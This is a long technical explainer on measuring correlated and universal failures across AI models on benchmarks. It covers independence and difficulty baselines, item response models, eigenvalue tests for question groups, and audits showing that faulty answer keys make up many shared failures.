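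The identity follows from the definition of covariance, which is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The product of two entries is 1 only when both models are wrong, so the covariance is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a list of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

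For A and B, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the second is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. They add up to 0.12, which matches the 12 shared failures in 100 items. The correlation equals kappa here, as it always does when the error rates are equal. Kappa is a rescaled covariance, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains in a comparison of vision models with people. It equals twice the covariance divided by one minus the expected agreement, which is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5 for A and B.

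Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (November 2026) used the identity in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study what happens when one model checks another. They measured how often two models accepted the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Across five datasets, this gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. They read each model's verdict both from its text output and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity.

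The probes shared fewer errors than the outputs. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did, pairs of outputs accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time and pairs of probes 9.1%. By the identity, most of this difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, which lowered the product of the error rates from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes were no more independent of each other, since the correlation term hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

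The same split explains why pairing models from different families, a common way to avoid shared mistakes, lowered the correlation between errors but did not consistently lower the rate of shared error. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The rate of shared error fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. Two of the five families had only one model each, both less accurate than average, and these models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, the rate with the second type was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

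Gorbett and colleagues used short true-or-false claims and switched off reasoning in the models that had it, so the percentages may not carry over to a panel of current models on a hard benchmark, though the arithmetic does. A varied panel is still worth having, but variety alone is unlikely to shorten the list of universal failures by much. Including more accurate models is a surer way to shorten it, because the share of questions that two models both get wrong can never exceed the error rate of the better one.

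### The independence baseline for a whole panel

Pairwise measures don't determine how many items the entire panel fails. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 items and every pair shares 12 misses, so that every kappa is 0.5. If all three pairs share the same 12 misses, the panel has 12 universal failures. If the third model solves 8 of the 12 items that each pair misses, the panel has only 4. Counting universal failures and comparing that count with chance therefore both require the full matrix.

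The *independence baseline* is the overlap to expect if each model's errors fell on items at random. For three models with error rates of 20%, 25% and 30%, the probability that all three miss a given item is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.015, so 100 items should produce 1.5 universal failures. The other outcomes follow in the same way. Exactly two models fail together with probability

(0.20 × 0.25 × 0.70) + (0.20 × 0.75 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.25 × 0.30) = 0.14

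where each bracket multiplies the error rates of the two models that fail by the success rate of the one that doesn't. The full set of probabilities is called a Poisson-binomial distribution. It is the ordinary binomial distribution, the one for repeated coin tosses, with a different probability for each coin.

| Models that fail the item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected items out of 100 | 42 | 42.5 | 14 | 1.5 |

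Even if the models failed independently, the observed number of universal failures would vary around 1.5. Five or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so finding eight is evidence that the models' failures are correlated, whereas two or three are consistent with independence and provide no such evidence.

When models are run several times, the baseline should use one factor per model, the share of items that model got wrong in every trial. Three models with three trials each fill nine rows of the matrix, but multiplying all nine error rates would give a baseline far too close to zero, because a model that fails an item once is likely to fail it again. In the ten-item example from the first section, the shares were 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, so the baseline is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.24 items, compared with the two universal failures in the panel.

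### Comparing the observed failures with the baseline

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the expected rate. The paper uses the term "systemic failure" for cases where every automated system fails the same person, such as a job applicant whom every company's screening software rejects. A ratio of 1 means that systemic failures are as common as expected by chance. The ten-item example has a ratio of 2/0.24, or about 8.

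An experiment by Bommasani and colleagues shows why accuracy can't replace this measure. They trained groups of models to make different predictions about the same people. In some groups, all the models trained on one sample of data, and in others, each model trained on a separate sample from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on one sample generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the researchers warn that counts of joint failures are so sensitive that trends can be inconsistent even in controlled experiments. Building the models on a shared pretrained model also had mixed effects.

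*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the baseline to commercial systems. It used an earlier audit of services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three services for each of three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of a text. In all eleven datasets, the baseline underestimated both how many items all three services got right and how many all three got wrong, while mixed results were mostly rarer than it predicted. The two excesses tend to occur together because, with fixed error rates, concentrating the failures on some items leaves more of the others free of failures. Differences in difficulty between items would produce both excesses, so neither proves that the services share a weakness.

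The ratio also has a weakness, which two of the speech datasets show. The percentages for each dataset come from the study, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Error rates | Observed joint failure | Expected | Ratio | Difference | Share of best system's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 | 10.2 points | 59% |
| FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 | 1.0 point | 53% |

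The overlap in FLUENT is about fifty times as strong as in DIGIT when measured by the ratio of observed to expected rates, but only a tenth as strong when measured by the difference between them. Accurate systems have a very low expected rate, so a few shared failures produce a very large ratio. Toups and colleagues found the same conflict on a set of face images that ten people had labelled. The excess of extreme outcomes grew with disagreement among the labellers when measured by the difference, but it was strongest where they agreed when measured by the ratio.

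The last column, the share of the best system's failures that no other system solved, is often easier to interpret. Bommasani and colleagues list this measure among their alternatives. It always lies between 0 and 100%, and it is similar for the two datasets, at a little over half. It isn't corrected for chance, so the expected count should still appear beside it.

A large panel makes the ratio useless. If fifteen models each missed 20% of items independently, all fifteen would miss a given item about three times in a hundred billion, so even one universal failure would make the ratio enormous. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that fifteen models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions in one set and the same 6 of 200 in another. Both rates are about 3%, with 95% intervals of 1.9% to 5.4% and 1.1% to 6.4%. The paper also tested a more realistic baseline, in which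 a single common factor produces the average correlation observed between pairs of models' errors. That baseline still predicted far fewer universal failures than occurred, even with only one model per developer. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few failures, but the result is another reason not to rely on the average pairwise correlation.

Universal failures can also persist while the models improve. Amazon's service classified 303 more texts correctly in 2021 than in 2020 on one sentiment dataset. It got 78 texts right that all three services had failed, but began to fail 78 others that both competitors already failed, so the number of joint failures didn't change. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues examined, about 10% of the newly correct answers were on items that both competitors failed, although such items made up 27% of the possible gains.

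### What a handful of shared failures permits

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of these measures because it reports overlap ratios for small numbers of failures. It gave three Llama models from Meta up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback after every wrong answer, then compared the questions each model still failed. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, all three models failed 5 of the 14 questions that at least one of them failed, an overlap ratio of 36%. On the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, all three failed 14 of 105, or 13%.

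If the failures were a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions, the 95% interval would run from 13% to 65% for AIME and from 7% to 21% for TriviaQA. The intervals overlap, so these counts aren't enough to show that the models' failures coincide more in competition mathematics than in trivia.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the generally low ratios that the models often fail different questions. They are right that most questions failed by one model were not failed by all three. But the overlap can still be much larger than it would be if the models failed independently, and their table lets us estimate that baseline. On GPQA, for example, 29 questions were failed by at least one model, the three pairs shared 3, 5 and 2 failures, and all three models shared 2. The models' failures therefore total 29 + 3 + 5 + 2 − 2 = 37. Under independence, the expected number of questions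 failed by all three is greatest if each model had a third of these failures. For 198 questions, it is therefore at most (37/3)³/198², or about 0.05, compared with the 2 observed.

| Benchmark | Questions | Distinct failures | Shared by all three | Overlap ratio | Expected by chance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 14 | 5 | 36% | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 64 | 9 | 14% | 0.14 |
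| GPQA | 198 | 29 | 2 | 7% | 0.05 |
| Five-digit multiplication | 450 | 141 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.8 |

The multiplication failures look unrelated, since chance alone could account for the single shared one. The overlap ratio on GPQA is also low, but the models shared at least 40 times as many failures as chance predicts. If their errors were independent, they would share two or more failures only about once in a thousand times. AIME has by far the highest overlap ratio, but its observed count is only about four times the chance baseline. Each model failed roughly a third of the AIME questions, so some overlap was bound to occur.

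Even two shared failures can thus be enough to rule out independence when the baseline is low. But two are too few to estimate how strong the overlap is, since one fewer on GPQA would have halved the ratio. The measures in this section also can't identify what the failed questions have in common. They would have the same values whether the five AIME questions were all geometry problems or just the hardest five on the exam.

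## Separating shared weakness from ordinary difficulty

The independence baseline treats all items as equally hard. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and models tend to fail the hard ones together even if they share no weakness. A researcher looking for a shared weakness therefore has to estimate how much overlap ordinary difficulty would produce on its own.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones. Three models each have a 5% chance of missing any easy item and an 80% chance of missing any hard one, independently of one another.

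| | 80 easy items | 20 hard items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected misses per model | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Expected universal failures | 80 × 0.05³ = 0.01 | 20 × 0.8³ = 10.24 | 10.25 |
| Independence baseline | | | 100 × 0.2³ = 0.8 |

Each model misses 20% of the items overall, so the independence baseline is 0.8 universal failures, but about 10 occur. Kappa for any two of these models is 0.56, higher than the 0.5 for models A and B in the previous section. Both measures suggest a strong connection between the models, although they are not connected.

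If the researcher knew which 20 items were hard, they could easily calculate a fair baseline. Finding 10 of them that every model failed would be unremarkable, but finding 16 or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time and would need another explanation.

### The same problem in independently written software

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The vote helps most if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that using separate teams is not enough to make failures independent, in a NASA memorandum titled *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They published a journal version, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, that December.

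They define the difficulty of an input, d, as the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability d². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over all inputs

P(both fail) = p² + variance of d

where p is the average failure rate. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the result in this form. In the example above, the difficulties of 0.05 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.09, so two models both fail 0.04 + 0.09 = 13% of the items. For three models, the corresponding quantity is the average of d³.

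When some inputs are harder than others, the variance in difficulty is above zero, so separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

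The effect can be large even when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, 99% of inputs cause no failures and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would have a failure rate below one in a billion, but because difficulty varies between inputs, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

Inputs that are difficult for programs written by one method may be easier for programs written by another. Popov and Littlewood describe a later extension for this case, which replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. The covariance can be negative, and the programs then fail together less often than they would by chance. Models from different developers could in principle behave this way, but the positive kappas in most comparisons suggest they usually don't.

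Difficulty in this sense includes every reason for failure, which may include a shared mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write a missile-launch program that 27 programmers had written for a well-known experiment in 1986. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

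Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. The task requires the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Some other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The researchers found these causes by reading the programs, whereas the failure counts alone would only have made the inputs look difficult.

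### The one-skill model as a baseline

Researchers rarely know in advance which items are hard, so they estimate difficulty from the answers. The usual tool is the *one-skill model*, which comes from educational testing. It gives each AI model one ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a slope, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The slope measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a model's ability is one unit below the item's difficulty, its chance of success is 27% with a slope of 1 and 5% with a slope of 3. For multiple-choice items, researchers often add a minimum chance of success, such as 25% with four options, to allow for guessing.

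The fitted model provides a baseline through simulation:

1. Fit the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the response matrix.
2. Create an artificial matrix by drawing each answer at random, using the probability from the formula.
3. Count the universal failures in the artificial matrix, or calculate any other measure of overlap.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and see where the real matrix falls among the results.

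The artificial models have nothing in common beyond the items' difficulties and slopes. If the real matrix has more overlap than 99% of the artificial ones, one skill probably doesn't explain all of the overlap.

This method can miss a shared weakness when it is applied to universal failures. If every model failed an item, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite unless the software limits it. A simulation that reuses the fitted difficulties will then produce roughly the same universal failures as the real matrix, so the comparison will always suggest that ordinary difficulty explains them. It is better to estimate the distribution of difficulty across the whole benchmark and draw new difficulties from it for each simulation. The prediction then depends on the assumed shape of that distribution, especially at the hard end, where there is the least evidence.

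Accounting for question difficulty can change the conclusion. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined two datasets from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. Most pairs of models agreed far more than expected under baselines that treat all questions alike. When the baseline included difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs agreement fell slightly below what was expected.

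This could mean that the one-skill model hides what the models share, rather than that they have little in common beyond finding the same questions hard. A second experiment by Jo and colleagues supports the first explanation. When they fitted the one-skill model to OpenAI's models alone, these seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The connections reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. With only similar models in the data, the fit had treated questions they all failed as hard and those they all solved as easy. Jo and colleagues call excessive agreement between models "monoculture", and write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists".

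Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the baseline gives each model its own probability of success on each item, set to 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed, so no agreement is left to explain. Researchers therefore can't choose the baseline from the data alone. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline should be allowed to explain, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

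This problem is worst when every model fails. If every model on a panel misreads logarithmic axes, the items that use them will simply get high difficulty ratings. An outside measure of difficulty can help, such as student results on the velocity-addition question that GPT-5.2 always failed, but few benchmarks have human results.

### Looking for groups of questions in the matrix

A response matrix might also show which questions belong together. If some models lack a piece of knowledge, they should fail all the questions that require it, and those questions should be right or wrong together across the panel. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether groups of this kind exist. The method works as follows:

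1. Keep only the questions with mixed results, which some models answered correctly and others did not.
2. For every pair of questions, calculate the correlation between their results. It is high if the same models tend to get both right.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting table of correlations. A large eigenvalue means that many questions tend to be right or wrong together. If all the questions were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1, and if 50 questions all had correlations of 0.1 with one another, the largest would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.
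4. Compare the large eigenvalues with those that chance would produce, since a limited number of models creates some correlation by accident.

Ali first applied the test to repeated runs of a single model. A model's knowledge stays the same from run to run, so missing knowledge can't make two questions go right in one run and wrong in the next. If questions vary together, the cause must be how the runs were set up. In twelve experiments that gave every answer its own random seed, the test found no groups of questions that varied together. For example, Llama-3-8B had mixed results on 173 questions over 100 runs. The largest eigenvalue was 4.97, below the limit of about 5.36 expected from chance for a table of that size.

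Groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples. With a shared seed, the largest eigenvalue for Qwen2.5-7B was 10.0, against a limit of 2.7. Each question received the same random numbers, so a draw that favoured the letter B on one question favoured it on all of them. The problem did not show in the total score, because gains on questions with the answer B cancelled losses on the others. With shared worked examples, the groups appeared partly because Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in them. Trials therefore need a separate seed for every answer, not just for every run.

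### A preference for certain letters

To compare models, Ali gave 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, to 24 open-weight models from ten families. Each model answered every question four times, with the options shifted one place each time so that the correct answer appeared once at each letter. Strong models get more questions right than weak ones, which makes results on all questions somewhat correlated. Ali therefore used the one-skill model as the baseline here, instead of assuming that the questions were independent.

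With the options in their original order, the largest eigenvalue reflected overall ability, as expected. But the second, at 49.9, was higher than in 99% of simulations that assumed a single skill and allowed for guessing. Some questions seemed to depend on a second skill or on knowledge that certain models lacked.

Moving the options showed that the groups followed the letter of the correct answer. When a question's answer moved from B to C, its results began to resemble those of questions whose answer had previously been C. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.64 with questions that had shared its new letter, and −0.06 to 0.16 with its own earlier position. Much of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies. Without it, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range of a one-skill model with guessing, although a smaller excess remained elsewhere.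 Removing any other single model barely changed the result.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the right answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for some letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The second eigenvalue was no longer unusual, and a combined test of the second, third and fourth showed only a slight excess, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the one-skill model.

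Even that excess is doubtful. The test's false-alarm rate is up to 8.7% instead of the intended 5%, and after correction the p-values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057. The excess disappeared when Ali dropped the 217 questions that had an unreadable reply from at least one model. It also disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of near-duplicates, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, but never when Ali removed five other models at random. So the excess probably comes more from a few closely related models than from the questions.

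The models in this study were small, with at most 22 billion parameters, and the best scored 72.8%. Stronger models may have weaker letter preferences. Rotating the options is still worth the small effort, particularly since a single biased model created a convincing false category.

Small groups may exist even though the test found no clear ones, because it can easily miss them. Ali planted artificial groups of nine questions in simulated runs of a single model, and the test found them in at most a quarter of the simulations. In the comparison between models, the test was checked with a second skill that affected 125 science and mathematics questions. It detected that skill more than 90% of the time if it was as strong as the first, but only about a fifth of the time if it was half as strong. The test would probably miss a weakness that affects a dozen questions with figures.

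### Why the matrix cannot sort universal failures

More models or a better test would not solve the problem for universal failures. Ali's first step has to remove every question on which all models had the same result, because a correlation compares how two columns vary. The column for a universal failure is all zeros, so its standard deviation is zero and calculating the correlation would mean dividing by zero.

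In the ten-item example from the first section, all three models failed items 8 and 9 in every trial. Their columns would be identical even if one item required reading a value from a graph and the other required the date of a treaty. With 50 items that every model failed in every trial, the matrix would have 50 identical columns, which would not show whether the items belong to one category, five or none.

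This is why studies that fit one-skill models usually drop such questions, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* did. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzed how 29 models did on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, about one in six, and the researchers removed these before studying how many skills the test measures. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) also dropped five of 22 exam questions because all 45 students had answered them identically. A finding such as "this benchmark measures one skill" therefore applies only to the questions that at least one participant solved and at least one missed.

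If a new model solved some of the universal failures, the columns for those items would vary, but the items would no longer be universal failures. They could still hint at a category. For example, if the model solves nine of 50 and all nine involve figures, figures are worth investigating. The items that every model still fails have to be categorized by the content of the questions, with help from the models' wrong answers.

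### More universal failures than one skill predicts

The matrix can still show whether there are too many universal failures in total. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which the previous section cited for its panel of fifteen models, makes this comparison with a much larger panel. It also proves the earlier point that pairwise overlaps can't determine how many items a whole panel fails. This is true even when every pair of models looks unrelated, as in these two cases, where each X marks a failure:

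| | Case 1: A | B | C | Case 2: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | | | | X | X | X |
| Item 2 | X | X | | X | | |
| Item 3 | X | | X | | X | |
| Item 4 | | X | X | | | X |

In both cases, each model fails two items and each pair of models shares one failure. This is the overlap expected by chance, so every kappa is 0. Yet only the second case has an item that every model fails.

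The large panel had 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems taken from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with open answers. The paper compares this with a one-factor model, a simple variant of the one-skill model in which all models are equally able and the difficulty of the problems follows a bell curve. The one-factor model predicts 2.1%, or about 7 problems, so the observed number was about 2.5 times the predicted number (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

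The prediction depends heavily on how correlation between models is measured. The ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros understates how closely the underlying chances of success are related. The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this by assuming that each one or zero records whether a hidden, normally distributed quantity passed a threshold. For these 67 models, the ordinary correlation averages 0.53 and the tetrachoric correlation 0.78. Using the ordinary figure in the one-factor model would have made the excess look 32-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The paper warns that its results for the fifteen-model panel used the ordinary figure and therefore exaggerate the gap.

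Treating all models as equal did not cause the excess. A more detailed version, with a separate error rate for each model and a separate correlation for each pair, still predicted only 2.3%. The excess also appeared in two other sets of open-ended problems, though each set had few universal failures.

| Problems | Models | Universal failures | Ratio to one-factor prediction | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
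| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 8.3 | 4.5 to 16 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 6.2 |

The ratio is larger for MATH-Hard because the correlation between models was lower there than on MATH-500, which reduced the predicted rate of universal failure. The actual rate was also lower, but only slightly. With the same correlation as MATH-500, the ratio for MATH-Hard would be 3.3.

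The paper attributes the excess to a core of problems that every model fails. If 5% of problems are in this core, the share that all models fail stays at or above 5% however many models are added, while the one-factor prediction keeps falling towards zero. Consistent with this, the ratio grew from 1 with two models to 2.5 with all 67.

This shows that the benchmark has more very hard problems than a bell curve predicts, but not why they are hard. The models may share a weakness, or the benchmark may contain a cluster of very difficult problems, as in the example with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, where the models had no special weakness. The result also depends on which models were tested. The panel left out dedicated reasoning models, and its best member solved only 83.6% of the problems, so one stronger model might have solved many of the 17.

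### The same questions without their options

The paper also found that universal failures can depend on the format of the question. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. The researcher then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. All 18 models failed 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of answers, or 13% (95% interval 6% to 22%).

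Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, since 18 models choosing at random among four options would all miss the same question only about 0.6% of the time. A model can also work backwards from the options or rule some out. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% without the options.

Three things complicate the comparison. The multiple-choice results came from 52 models, and a larger group has more chances to solve each question. Five language models judged the free answers by majority vote. The count would have risen from 10 to 19 if all five had to accept an answer, and fallen to 3 if one acceptance were enough. Removing the options may also have left some questions without a clear answer, such as one that asks which of several compounds reacts fastest when the compounds were listed only in the options. The paper reports no check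 for this.

### Could defective items explain the excess?

If an item's answer key is wrong, every model that solves the item correctly is marked wrong, no matter how many models are tested. Defective items would therefore produce the kind of core that the paper describes. The one-factor model predicts about 7 universal failures on MATH-500 and 17 occurred, so about ten wrong keys among the 330 problems, or 3%, would account for the whole excess.

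The paper does not test this possibility for mathematics. It corrected a fault in answer extraction and re-marked the stored answers, but it did not check the answer keys of the 17 problems. In the medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, a newer model flagged the keys of 61% of the universal failures as faulty. If the same share of the 17 were faulty, about seven valid problems would remain, as the one-factor model predicts. Mathematics keys are probably more reliable than medical ones, so the true share may well be lower, but the excess is too small to rule out faulty keys.

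The programming problems provide better evidence. The researcher kept only those for which the marking program accepted a known correct solution, which left 63 of 140. A broken marking program can't explain why every model failed five of these, although an unclear problem statement still could. The excess was about threefold, but this is based on only five failures.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough numerical estimates, so each error had a size and a direction. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.69 even after the researchers adjusted for a general tendency related to the size of the answer. An audit of the answer key flagged possible errors for 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only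 5.3%, so bad keys were not the main source of the shared error. That result covers all of the study's questions, though, and defective items are likely to make up a much larger share of a list containing only questions that every model failed.

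## Checking whether the question or the answer key is at fault

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key. These questions hardly change a model's average score, but they can come to make up most of the list of questions that every model fails. As models improve, they solve more of the valid questions, which drop off the list, but the 30 stay on it unless a model happens to give the wrong answer in the key.

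| Share of valid questions that every model fails | Valid questions on the list | Wrongly keyed questions on the list | Wrongly keyed share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 5% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys of 612 questions. It faulted none of the keys for the 60 questions that all twelve models had solved, 60 (13%) of those for the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and 65 (61%) of those for the 107 questions that all twelve had missed. The contrast was sharper for keys it judged simply wrong, which numbered 4 among the 445 and 18 among the 107. No clinician confirmed these verdicts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

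### Audits of coding, mathematics and science benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real public software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, which must then pass tests that the model can't see. These tests are the answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

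In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For one task, the description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

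OpenAI selected the 138 tasks using one model, which may have solved some of them in some runs, so they are not universal failures. The 59.4% fault rate applies only to these tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty. All 500 had already passed an expert review, in which three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks. An earlier quality check is therefore not a good enough reason to skip auditing the failures.

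A task's absence from the list of universal failures doesn't prove that it is sound, because models sometimes solve faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model can also solve a faulty task if it was trained on the published solution.

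OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

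The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and failed about 144. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. This shortens the list of tasks that all models fail, because models get credit for tasks they haven't solved.

Epoch AI audited all of FrontierMath, including problems that models had solved. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. For the version released that June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

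Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". Each problem has one exact answer, so a wrong sign in the reference calculation is enough to make every correct answer count as wrong. The corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking much the same.

Before the corrections, 43% of the problems had gone unsolved by every model in all of Epoch AI's runs. Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, also 43%. The match may be a coincidence, and the two groups may not contain the same problems. But there were enough faulty problems to account for most of the unsolved ones, so it would have been a mistake to assume that the unsolved problems showed what models can't do in mathematics.

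The top model in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* misses only about seven questions, so even a low rate of errors in the answer key could explain its failures. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a study of ten widely used machine-learning test sets in which at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. At that rate, GPQA Diamond would have six or seven wrong answers in its key. Its true rate could be higher or lower, but nobody can tell whether the remaining failures reflect weaknesses in the models without checking those few questions.

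### Questions that have lost a figure or a case description

Figures can be missing from the benchmark itself, as well as lost on the way to the models. *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports many failures involving missing material in a benchmark of 10,198 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover two finance qualifications, the CFA for investment analysts and the FRM for risk managers. Seventeen models answered each question once, and all 17 got 188 of them wrong. Every model gave a readable answer to all 188, so unreadable or cut-off answers did not cause these failures.

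Of the 188 questions, 141 lacked material that the models needed, such as a table, a figure or a description of the case, and the other 47 were complete. Finance exams often ask several questions about one shared case or exhibit. Splitting such a set into separate questions can leave out the shared material, so a question might ask for a company's return on equity without giving its accounts.

Missing material was much more common in questions that few models solved. Lin and colleagues call a question easy if at least two-thirds of the panel solved it and hard if at most a third did, after adjusting to give equal weight to models they ran themselves and models they accessed online. About 10% of the easy questions were incomplete, compared with 39% of the medium and 74% of the hard questions.

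Calculation questions with numerical options make up 20% of the benchmark but only 6% of the hard questions that are complete. They make up 46% of the hard questions with missing material, which raises their share of all hard questions to about 36%. A researcher who skipped the audit would see only the 36% and might wrongly report that models are weak at calculation.

Removing incomplete questions also lowers the share of calculation questions in the whole benchmark, so 20% is no longer quite the right comparison. If calculation makes up 46% of incomplete questions at every level of difficulty, it makes up about 11% of complete ones. The 6% is still well below that, so the conclusion doesn't change.

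The exam stages showed the same pattern. CFA Level II looks like a weak spot only when incomplete questions are counted. Its questions make up 22% of the benchmark and 42% of the universal failures, but among the hard questions that are complete, their share is 0.73 times their share of the benchmark.

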